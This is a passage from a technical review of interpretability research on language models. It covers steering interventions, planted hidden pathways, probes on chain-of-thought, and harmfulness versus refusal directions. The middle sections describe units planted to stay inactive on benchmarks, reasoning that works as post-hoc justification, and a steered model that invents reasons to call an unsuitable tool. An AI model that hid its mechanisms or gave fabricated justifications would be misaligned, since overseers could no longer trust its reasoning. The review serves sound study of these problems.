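| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after the push: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B after the push: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The push changes both answers to "A". It changes the second B's answer through neuron 1, which also responds to a natural A, but it changes the first B's answer entirely through neuron 3, which doesn't respond to any natural activation. The difference between class averages was the better direction for steering in an earlier example, but here it gives the right answer through the wrong neuron for one of the two B's.

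A hidden pathway can also have effects that a test misses. In an extended version of the network, neuron 3 also contributes to a third answer, "C". After the push, a signal from the context that is normally too weak to produce "C" can become enough to produce it. A researcher who never tested the push with that signal present would not see this effect.

Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. The table supports the claim that this push can make the network answer "A", but not that the network normally tells A from B by the same route. Grant and colleagues note that a researcher may want to push an activation in an ignored direction to confirm that the model ignores it.

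One study reduced divergence by adding a penalty to DAS that pulls each swapped activation towards the average of natural activations with the same variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty made the swapped activations more natural without lowering interchange accuracy. In a synthetic task, directions learned from the penalty alone also transferred better to classes they were not fitted to. But a smaller divergence can still trigger a hidden pathway, and the study did not establish how to recognize a pernicious divergence.

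The software library *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) tries to detect such interventions in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It flags a patched activation that lies far from the natural ones, and labels the divergence harmless if the patch has a small effect and pernicious if it has a large one. This rule would wrongly label a distant patch pernicious if it had a large effect through the model's normal mechanism, and it would miss a nearby patch that worked through a hidden pathway. Researchers need cases with a known mechanism to find out how often such mistakes happen.

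### Planting hidden pathways

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created such cases by adding hidden pathways to four language models (Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B). In one task, the models chose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, they chose between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". An intervention counted as successful if it changed the model's answer to the one the source input called for.

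Each planted unit reads the vector x that enters a later feed-forward step and computes

planted unit = max(0, u·x − b)

Here u is a fixed direction, and b is slightly higher than the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore inactive on all those prompts, and the model answers them as before. An intervention that raises u·x above b activates the unit, which then affects the output.

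The researchers know the true mechanism because they can switch the planted pathways off. They ran each intervention with the pathways on and with them off. An intervention that succeeded only with the pathways on had depended on a mechanism that the original model does not have. The study covered 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations.

The pathways came in four types. One consisted of new units that affected the output directly, another drove one existing neuron, and a third drove 64. The type that was hardest to detect drove 128 existing neurons but kept each within its natural range, so only the combination of values was unusual.

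### Why distance fails as a warning

Liu and Chen first tested whether distance from natural activations could identify successful interventions that relied on a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures did worse than guessing, with AUCs between 0.21 and 0.46. The interventions that relied on the planted pathway were usually closer to natural activations than those that worked through the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest this may be because a small change in activations can flip the decision through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

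Reversing the rule, so that small distances raise suspicion, would not solve the problem. For "is" and "are" in the two Pythia models, neither version would work well, because the AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.62. The reversed rule would also depend on how strongly the researchers made the planted units push. Mahalanobis distance, the measure in Nadaf's library, was inconsistent, with AUCs from 0.28 to 0.82.

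Distance also cannot distinguish a change that affects later layers from one that doesn't. In a small synthetic network, distance thresholds that caught 90 percent of the pernicious cases also flagged at least 93 percent of the harmless ones.

### A test further downstream

Liu and Chen therefore looked at what happens after the intervention. For each later feed-forward neuron, they recorded the range of values it takes in natural runs that give the same answer as the altered run. They then repeated the intervention while holding every neuron within its range, and calculated

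hidden-pathway contribution = preference lost / typical preference on natural inputs

where the preference is the difference between the scores of the two possible answers. A contribution near 0 means that the answer survives when later neurons behave normally. A contribution above 1 means that out-of-range activity supplied more than the model's typical preference.

For the three types of pathway that push individual neurons out of range, the test had AUCs between 0.82 and 1.00 on every model. Part of this success comes from how the researchers defined the right answer. They defined it by switching the unit off, and holding a new planted unit in range is nearly the same thing, because the unit is always 0 on natural inputs.

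The test did much worse on pathways that keep every neuron within range, with AUCs between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A refined version, which first moves the later activity towards nearby natural patterns, reached 0.73 to 0.85 on most of these cases but only 0.48 on Qwen2.5-7B's pronouns. Both versions check only feed-forward neurons at the final token, so they can miss a pathway that runs through attention or another position.

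### What DAS finds when a shortcut exists

DAS is trained to find whatever directions give the right outputs, so it can learn to use a hidden pathway if that works better than the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen ran DAS on the models with planted pathways. They counted a successful intervention as dominated by the planted pathways if those pathways supplied more than half of the preference for the answer.

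| Model | Pronouns, out-of-range pathways | "Is" or "are", out-of-range pathways | Pronouns, in-range pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% | 17% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% | 16% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% | 25% |

On the pronoun task, planted pathways that could push neurons out of range dominated in 81 to 100 percent of the successes. The shares were lower on the "is"/"are" task, where the models' own signal is strong. In GPT-2, DAS mostly did not use the planted pathways on the "is"/"are" task.

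These percentages depend on how useful the researchers made the pathways, so they do not estimate how often DAS gives misleading results in ordinary models. But they show that a high success rate is weak evidence about the natural mechanism if an easier pathway exists. In GPT-2's pronoun task with out-of-range pathways, DAS succeeded on 87 to 91 percent of examples, which alone would have given an observer no reason for suspicion.

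The researchers also prevented DAS from using the direction it had found in the original model and the 32 directions along which the activations varied most. DAS still succeeded on 8 to 26 percent of pronoun examples with out-of-range pathways, and planted pathways dominated at least 76 percent of those successes. If a search still works after researchers exclude the likely encoding, it may therefore have found a different mechanism rather than a second copy of the variable.

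In GPT-2, penalizing unusual later activity cut the share of pronoun-task successes dominated by out-of-range pathways from at least 98.5 percent to less than 5 percent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent. The penalty did not fix the restricted searches. It made them succeed less often, but at least 92 percent of their successes still went through planted pathways.

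### Models with nothing planted

Liu and Chen then applied the downstream test to the original models. In GPT-2 and both Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of the successes of standard interventions had a hidden-pathway contribution above 1. They also ran restricted searches in Pythia-6.9B, excluding only the main direction of variation and the direction that DAS had already found. These searches succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks, and none of the successes had a hidden-pathway contribution above 1, probably because the real signal extends over more directions than the researchers had excluded.

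Standard interventions on Qwen2.5-7B again showed no reliance on out-of-range activity, but this time the same restricted search crossed the threshold in 49 of 154 successes for "is" and "are" and in 10 of 71 for pronouns. All of these cases came from interventions at the final token and involved normally active neurons that went outside their usual ranges. Liu and Chen call them candidates because nobody knows the model's true mechanism. Holding neurons in range can also exaggerate a pathway's contribution if later layers react to the change.

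The near absence of cases in GPT-2 and Pythia is reassuring about only some kinds of hidden pathway. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold detected 80 to 94 percent of wrong-mechanism successes when neurons left their ranges, but at most 2.6 percent when they stayed within them. The interventions also changed the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider misleading directions less likely, so these results don't test their prediction about the inside of feed-forward steps.

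### When the map can be any function

All the misleading directions so far were linear, and a researcher who allows more complicated encodings faces a worse problem. The definition of causal abstraction permits any invertible function in place of the rotation that DAS learns. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with this freedom, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

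- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
- At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The earlier addition example, in which the proposed algorithm first computes the running total a + b, illustrates how this can happen. The researcher uses an invertible function to split each activation into two parts and labels them "running total" and "everything else". The researcher then swaps the first part between two inputs and uses the inverse function to turn the combination back into an activation.

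Most of these combinations never occur naturally, so the network's ordinary behavior doesn't constrain what the inverse function does with them. The function can turn each one into whatever activation makes the network output the algorithm's predicted answer. The two parts can contain enough information to identify both inputs, so a complicated enough function can always compute that answer. The function then does the addition, and the network only converts the final activation into an output.

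The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues found that practical searches can also succeed on networks that don't solve it. They replaced the rotation in DAS with an invertible neural network and tested Pythia models on the task of naming the person mentioned only once. The algorithm they tried to match to the models first identifies the order in which the names appear. Interchange accuracy reached 100 percent even on untrained models with random weights.

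A nonlinear map can also make different layers look alike. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, rotations worked well in the first two layers of a small network but much worse in the third. This suggests the intermediate results are present early and then disappear. With the nonlinear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers, so the apparent location of the variable depended on the map.

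Testing on new examples offers some protection, because the theorem guarantees only that a suitable function exists. A search may not find that function from limited data, and the function may not work on other inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map failed. But its perfect score on the random models was also measured on new examples, so a held-out test has to differ from the training data in ways that expose memorization.

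### The case for assuming linearity

To intervene on V, a researcher must first decide which part of the activation encodes it. A rotation and a nonlinear function divide the same activation differently, and a swap can succeed under one division and fail under the other. Running more swaps does not show which division is right, because each swap depends on a division the researcher has already chosen.

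Sutter and colleagues call the choice of how complex a map to allow the nonlinear representation dilemma. A linear map may miss a variable that the model encodes nonlinearly, while an unrestricted map can find almost any variable in almost any network. They know of no principled way to choose a level of complexity in between. Researchers debating how powerful a probe should be faced the same difficulty and never resolved it.

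One reason to prefer linear maps is that later layers can read a linear encoding directly. A complicated map may extract something that no later layer could. Linear maps also have much less capacity to carry out the algorithm themselves.

The training history of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model gives some empirical support. The model began to learn the name task only after about 3,000 training steps. The most complicated nonlinear map had nearly perfect interchange accuracy throughout, even before training began. The linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance and approached 100 percent only at the end. A score that rises as the model learns the task is more likely to reflect what the model has learned than one that was nearly perfect from the start.

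Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so even a rotation may perform part of the task itself. Requiring linearity can also produce false negatives, as it did for the black and white discs in Othello-GPT. It does not rule out misleading successes either, since the direction in GPT-2's feed-forward step and the DAS results with planted pathways came from linear methods.

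Random networks can serve as a control for the map, as they do for probes. A researcher can fit the same kind of map to a copy of the model with random weights, then compare the two scores on names or phrases left out of both fits. If the random copy scores as well as the trained model, the score reflects the power of the map and isn't evidence that training produced the proposed algorithm.

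## When the decoded variable is the model's own decision

The labels for a truth probe come from facts about the world, but in other studies, researchers label each activation with what the model did next, such as which answer it gave, whether it called a tool, or whether it refused a request. V and Y then nearly coincide, so a high probe score shows only that the activation is correlated with the output. The activation might help cause the decision, or it might only match a decision that the model makes through a different mechanism. Neuroscientists have faced the same problem in animal studies for decades.

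### Neurons that predict an animal's choice

*Sensory integration dynamics in a hierarchical network* (Urai and Murphy, 2016) traces the problem to an experiment by Britten and colleagues. A monkey watched a cloud of moving dots and judged its main direction while the researchers recorded from single neurons in MT, a visual area that responds to motion. A neuron's firing rate predicted the monkey's judgment, even across repeated showings of identical dots. Neuroscientists measure this link with choice probability, which works like a probe's AUC, with chance at 0.5.

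When an experiment repeats the same stimulus, differences in the stimulus can't explain a correlation between internal activity and the decision. This control isn't available for a language model, because the model computes essentially the same activations each time it receives the same prompt. A probe on the prompt's activations can only use differences between prompts, so the input remains a possible common cause of the activations and the decision.

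*Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* (Hou, Laamerad and colleagues, 2026) lists three explanations for a correlation between a neuron's activity and a decision when the stimulus is fixed. The neuron's activity may influence the decision, the decision may feed back to the neuron, or something else, such as a recent reward or a planned movement, may influence both. *A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas* adds that a neuron's activity can correlate with the decision merely because the neuron is connected to another neuron that receives a signal related to the decision.

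Several of these explanations can be true at once. In *Sensory integration dynamics in a hierarchical network explains choice probabilities*, Wimmer, Compte and colleagues (2015) simulated a network in which sensory activity influenced the choice less as a trial went on, while feedback from the decision grew stronger. Choice probability stayed above chance throughout, although its source changed.

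### Silencing parietal cortex

*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates et al., 2016) compared MT with the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), which many researchers believed accumulated the evidence for a decision. LIP looked like the better candidate for the decision itself because its neurons had an average choice probability of 0.70, compared with 0.54 in MT, and their firing rose or fell gradually at a rate that depended on the strength of the motion.

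The researchers then silenced each area with muscimol, a drug that stops neurons from firing. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5 percent. Silencing LIP reduced it by only 3.7 percent, which was not statistically significant. LIP seemed to matter far less to the monkeys' choices than MT, even though LIP activity predicted those choices better.

A failed injection cannot explain the null result, because electrodes confirmed that the neurons had stopped firing and the same injections had an effect when the monkeys chose freely between two remembered targets. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* (Christopoulos, Kagan and Andersen, 2018) also reports an effect on free choices. Silencing LIP on one side of the brain reduced choices of targets on the opposite side by 23 to 36 percent when the monkeys responded with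 their eyes, but by only 11 to 12 percent when they responded with a hand. Whether LIP appears to matter therefore depends on the task and on how the monkeys respond.

In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) then found a deficit in perceptual decisions too. They silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue as the earlier study and followed four monkeys trial by trial. In the first 100 trials after the first inactivation, all four chose the target on the affected side less often. This bias faded almost completely by trial 500 while the neurons were still silenced, apparently because other neurons had taken over. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias also shrank from one session to the next.

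Katz and colleagues had looked for signs of such compensation and found none. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier injections missed many of the relevant neurons, which would have made the effects weaker and the compensation faster. They conclude that "causation does not imply necessity". But the deficit they found was mainly a bias against one side, and the effects on sensitivity were inconsistent. The experiment shows that LIP can affect these choices, but it doesn't show that LIP does so by accumulating evidence about motion.

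A language model with frozen weights can't learn from one run to the next to compensate for an intervention, but it can still compensate within a run, through backup components or in the many tokens of reasoning it writes afterward.

Silencing can also show that a choice signal is not a cause. Hou and colleagues recorded local field potentials, voltage fluctuations that partly reflect the input reaching an area and persist when the local neurons stop firing. At frequencies between 30 and 70 cycles per second, choice probability was 0.526 before silencing and 0.521 afterwards. The silenced neurons could no longer pass signals on, so the remaining choice signal could not have influenced the choice through them.

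Between 70 and 150 cycles per second, choice probability fell from 0.521 to 0.501, which is chance. Hou and colleagues consider this consistent with a causal role. The inference is weaker here because activity in this band closely follows local firing, so silencing the neurons would have removed even a choice signal that they had merely received as feedback. Timing did not resolve this either, because the signals in the two bands appeared about 101 and 110 milliseconds after the stimulus, with no reliable difference.

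### Answers that a probe can read before the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model settles on its answer before writing this reasoning, the reasoning may be only a justification. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such early answers in five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, using four kinds of yes-or-no question.

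Their probe used the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Its direction was the difference between the average activations that preceded "yes" and "no" answers. The researchers varied which letter stood for which answer, so the probe could not succeed by detecting the letter. They also tested what happened to correct answers when they removed the reasoning or replaced it with reasoning that contained a mistake:

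| Question | AUC of the probe | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by mistaken reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Is the action socially acceptable? | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Is the sentence about sports plausible? | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Does the conclusion follow logically? | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

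(Each range covers the five models.)

The lower scores on logical deduction make sense because reasoning helped most there, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4 to 89.6 percent. The model therefore probably worked out many of those answers while writing its reasoning.

On the other questions, the probes seem to detect the model's own judgment and not the correct answer. Qwen 2.5 1.5B was right about only 67.2 percent of the anachronism questions, yet the AUC for its own answers was 0.988. If "yes" and "no" are correct equally often, even a perfect reading of the correct answer would have an AUC of at most about 0.80 for this model's answers. (This assumes that few of the errors were answers that the researchers could not parse.)

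The model's final answer still might not depend on this early judgment. The same features of the question could produce both the judgment at the end of the prompt and a matching answer, which the model reaches by reasoning from the question's text without using the judgment.

Cox and colleagues regard removing the reasoning as a direct test of whether the model had its answer before it reasoned. They replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and a phrase that introduces the answer. However, the model can compute the answer in the forward pass at the end of that phrase. An unchanged answer therefore shows that the model did not need the written reasoning, but not that it had an answer at the end of the prompt. On logical deduction, for example, removing the reasoning changed at most 20 percent of answers, even though the probes were weak on that task.

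The probes were almost perfect on questions about anachronisms, but mistaken reasoning still changed more than half of the answers. So a probe may be able to decode a model's early answer even when the model then follows the written reasoning to a different one.

### Steering throughout the reasoning

To test for causal influence, Cox and colleagues pushed activations along the probe's direction at every token the model generated, then compared the results with pushes of the same size in random directions perpendicular to the probe's. Pushing along the probe's direction flipped more answers for every model and task. Random pushes flipped up to about half of the answers, as we would expect if a badly disrupted model guesses between two options. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, mainly because random pushes affected them less.

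The researchers acknowledge that prediction and causal influence together are not enough to show that the direction represents an answer the model has already chosen. They consider two alternatives. The first is that the pushes only damage the model's reasoning. They argue against this by citing the comparison with random directions and the steered models' coherent arguments from invented premises, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The second is that the push changes the written reasoning, which then changes the answer. They reply that steered models sometimes stated true premises and then gave an answer that did not follow from them.

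Neither reply is conclusive. Another language model classified the steered responses, and the researchers checked its consistency by having it classify a random sample of 200 twice. On the first pass, it judged that 108 of these had both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow, which looks like damaged reasoning. Only 47 argued coherently from false premises, and 40 drew an unsupported conclusion from true ones. As Cox and colleagues acknowledge, an unsupported conclusion could also come from steering acting directly on the answer, because the steering continued while the model stated its answer.

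The steering also began only after the end of the prompt, so it never changed the activation that the probe had used. Pushing at different positions would test different claims:

| Where the researcher pushes | What a changed answer would show |
|---|---|
| Only at the last token of the prompt | The activation that the probe uses can affect the answer |
| Only while the model writes its reasoning | The direction can affect the answer during the reasoning |
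| Only while the model states its answer | The direction can affect the choice of answer directly |
| At every token after the prompt | The direction can affect the answer during the reasoning, directly, or both |

The experiment belongs in the last row. It supports the researchers' cautious conclusion that a meaningful direction available before the reasoning begins can influence the answer. They leave open whether steering changes a decision the model has already made.

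Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, which its developers trained to reason before answering. The probe's AUC on anachronisms was again above 0.9, but steering along its direction flipped hardly more answers than steering along random directions. They speculate that this kind of model relies more on its written reasoning. However, steering may also have failed because the probe's direction was the wrong one to use.

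### Deciding whether to call a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how well a linear probe could predict whether two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call a tool, such as a function that looks up the weather. Before the first token of reasoning, the probe predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 on both benchmarks. The AUC dropped when the models were about 5 percent of the way through their reasoning and was close to 1 at the end. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80 percent of the time.

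The prompt may explain much of the probe's early success. Each prompt lists the available tools, and the list can be empty. A probe that detected only an empty list, or a poor match between the tools and the request, would predict many decisions correctly. The early score should therefore be compared with that of a simple classifier that uses only these features.

The researchers also steered along the difference between the average activations that preceded calling and not calling a tool. Their strongest pushes changed the following shares of decisions:

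| Model | Benchmark | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, without reasoning | When2Call | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, without reasoning | BFCL | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, with reasoning | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, with reasoning | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

In a control experiment, pushing along a direction that separates true from false in an unrelated task flipped no decisions. This is a more demanding comparison than a random direction, because the control direction also corresponds to something the model represents.

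Unlike the steering in Cox and colleagues' experiment, this steering was also applied while the model processed the prompt. It therefore changed the activation that the probe had used, but it also changed all the later ones.

In one example, a user asked to hear the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool could only set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B replied that it could not play the song. With steering, it generated a rationale for setting the volume to 100 and then did so. On When2Call, two language models used as judges agreed about 58 of the tool calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B, and they classified 53 of those 58 as relying on invented facts or intentions.

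Esakkiraja and colleagues interpret such reasoning as a justification for a decision that the steering had already changed. But the model was also steered while it wrote the reasoning, so the steering could have led it to write a false claim, which could then have led it to call the tool. Qwen3-4B's results are consistent with this, because the same steering changed more decisions when the model reasoned first. They do not prove it, because a model that writes more is also steered at more tokens. Copying the steered reasoning into a run without steering would test whether the text itself matters. If the model still called the tool, the text alone would be enough to change the decision.

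### The final answer or the next word

A probe applied during a model's reasoning can also detect the next word rather than a decision. Just before the model names a possible answer, its activation must contain the information needed to produce that name. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) separated the two by finding places where the next word and the decision differ.

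They gave models artificial puzzles with several candidate answers and kept only the runs that ended with the right one. In each run they looked for the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, provided it had not yet named the right one. At these positions, they trained one probe to predict the candidate that the model was about to name and another to predict its final answer:

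| Model | Accuracy for the next candidate (baseline) | Accuracy for the final answer (baseline) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

The probes could detect what the model was about to write but almost nothing about its final answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, probe accuracy for the final answer was 18 percent sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, and 86 percent one token before. Someone who probed only that last position might conclude that the model had already decided on its answer, when the probe may have detected only the next word.

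Han and colleagues checked whether the probe was sensitive enough by adding an artificial signal for the final answer to the activations. The probe detected the signal at a tenth of its full strength, although a model might encode its own answer in a form that the probe would miss.

The pattern reversed when Qwen3-8B reasoned about general-knowledge questions. There, a different kind of probe decoded the final answer much better than it decoded the next candidate. The model, task, positions and probe had all changed, so it is unclear which change caused the reversal.

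This ambiguity matters most for probes close to the output. Probes on the tool-calling models reach an AUC near 1 at the end of the reasoning, just before the model acts, which is weak evidence of an earlier decision. The problem affects Cox and colleagues' probes less, because their models still had to write their reasoning before stating an answer.

### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

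Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so harmfulness and refusal usually occur together. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it accepted. The labels are the same whether V is "the request is harmful" or "the model will refuse". The two variables are perfectly aliased, as on the ally trials of the secret-bit game, so no test on more requests of these two kinds can show which one the probe has learned.

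Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, added the two missing groups: harmless requests that the model refused and harmful requests that it accepted. They then checked which original group each new one resembled at the last token of the request and at the last token of the complete prompt, which includes formatting tokens after the request.

| Position | Refused harmless requests resemble | Accepted harmful requests resemble | What the grouping follows |
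|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests | Harmfulness |
| Last token of the complete prompt | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests | Refusal |

They derived a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from these activations. The two were nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, but shifting a harmless request's activations along either one made the model refuse the request. Refusal rates therefore could not show whether the harmfulness direction changed the model's judgment of the request or just triggered a refusal.

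Zhao and colleagues separated these possibilities by changing the question. After describing the request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A harmful request, which normally calls for a negative reply, therefore called for "Certainly".

For a harmless request, such as one about making a cake, the unsteered model answered "No". Pushing towards harmfulness changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing towards refusal generally left it at "No". A push with no effect would also leave the answer at "No", but for a harmful request, pushing towards refusal changed the unsteered model's answer from "Certainly" to "No". The refusal direction therefore seems to favor negative replies even when they are wrong.

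The harmfulness direction makes the model refuse an ordinary request and answer "Certainly" when asked whether the request is harmful. It is hard to explain both responses as a push towards particular words, but a change in the model's judgment would explain them.

The two directions may be mislabeled. A model that says "No" to the question about harm is answering it, so the refusal direction may represent negative wording more than a decision to decline. The harmfulness direction may represent something that usually accompanies harm, such as a dangerous topic. What refusal depends on may also vary between models. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, patched parts of activations between matched requests in the open-weight model OLMo-3. Patching a single harm direction affected refusal about as much as patching a wider set of moral directions,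 but the model's moral judgments changed more as more directions were patched. In a less thorough comparison, a Llama model's refusals did respond to broader moral content.

### Finding inputs on which the variable and the output disagree

The harmfulness experiment combines two steps that also work for other decisions. First, the researchers found inputs on which the variable and the output disagree. These inputs showed which variable each activation tracks, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, the researchers then intervened on each variable separately. They used a reversed question, for which the two interventions should produce different answers, so the answers showed which variable each intervention had changed. In the a + b + c example, each hypothesis likewise predicted a different sum.

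Such inputs can be hard to find, because a well-trained model rarely refuses a harmless request or accepts a harmful one. When a model does refuse a harmless request, the request probably sounds harmful, so the researcher should compare it with similarly worded requests that the model accepts.

For tool calls, the variable could be whether a suitable tool is available. It does not match the output when the model calls an unsuitable tool or ignores a suitable one. A researcher could derive one direction for suitability and another for calling, shift the model's activations along each separately, and ask the model whether any of its tools fits the request. Only the shift along the suitability direction should change the answer.

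Testing whether a model commits early to an answer requires a different comparison. If V is defined as the answer the model will give, no input can separate it from Y. The researcher can instead compare the answer the model leans towards at the end of the prompt with the answer it finally gives. When random sampling produces different answers to the same prompt in two runs, the activation at the end of the prompt is the same in both. That activation can make one answer more likely, but it cannot explain why the two runs ended differently.

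To test whether the early leaning affects the answer, a researcher could take a question on which the model leans towards "no" and, at the last token of the prompt only, replace the activation's component along the probe's direction with the component from a question on which the model leans towards "yes". The researcher would do this once with the original reasoning text held fixed and once with the model free to write new reasoning. If the answer changed with the text fixed, the leaning would have an effect that bypasses the written reasoning. If it changed only when the model wrote new reasoning, the effect would depend on the text. If it changed in neither case, the model might not use the leaning, or other tokens in the prompt might carry a copy of it, much as other neurons seem to have taken over when LIP was silenced.
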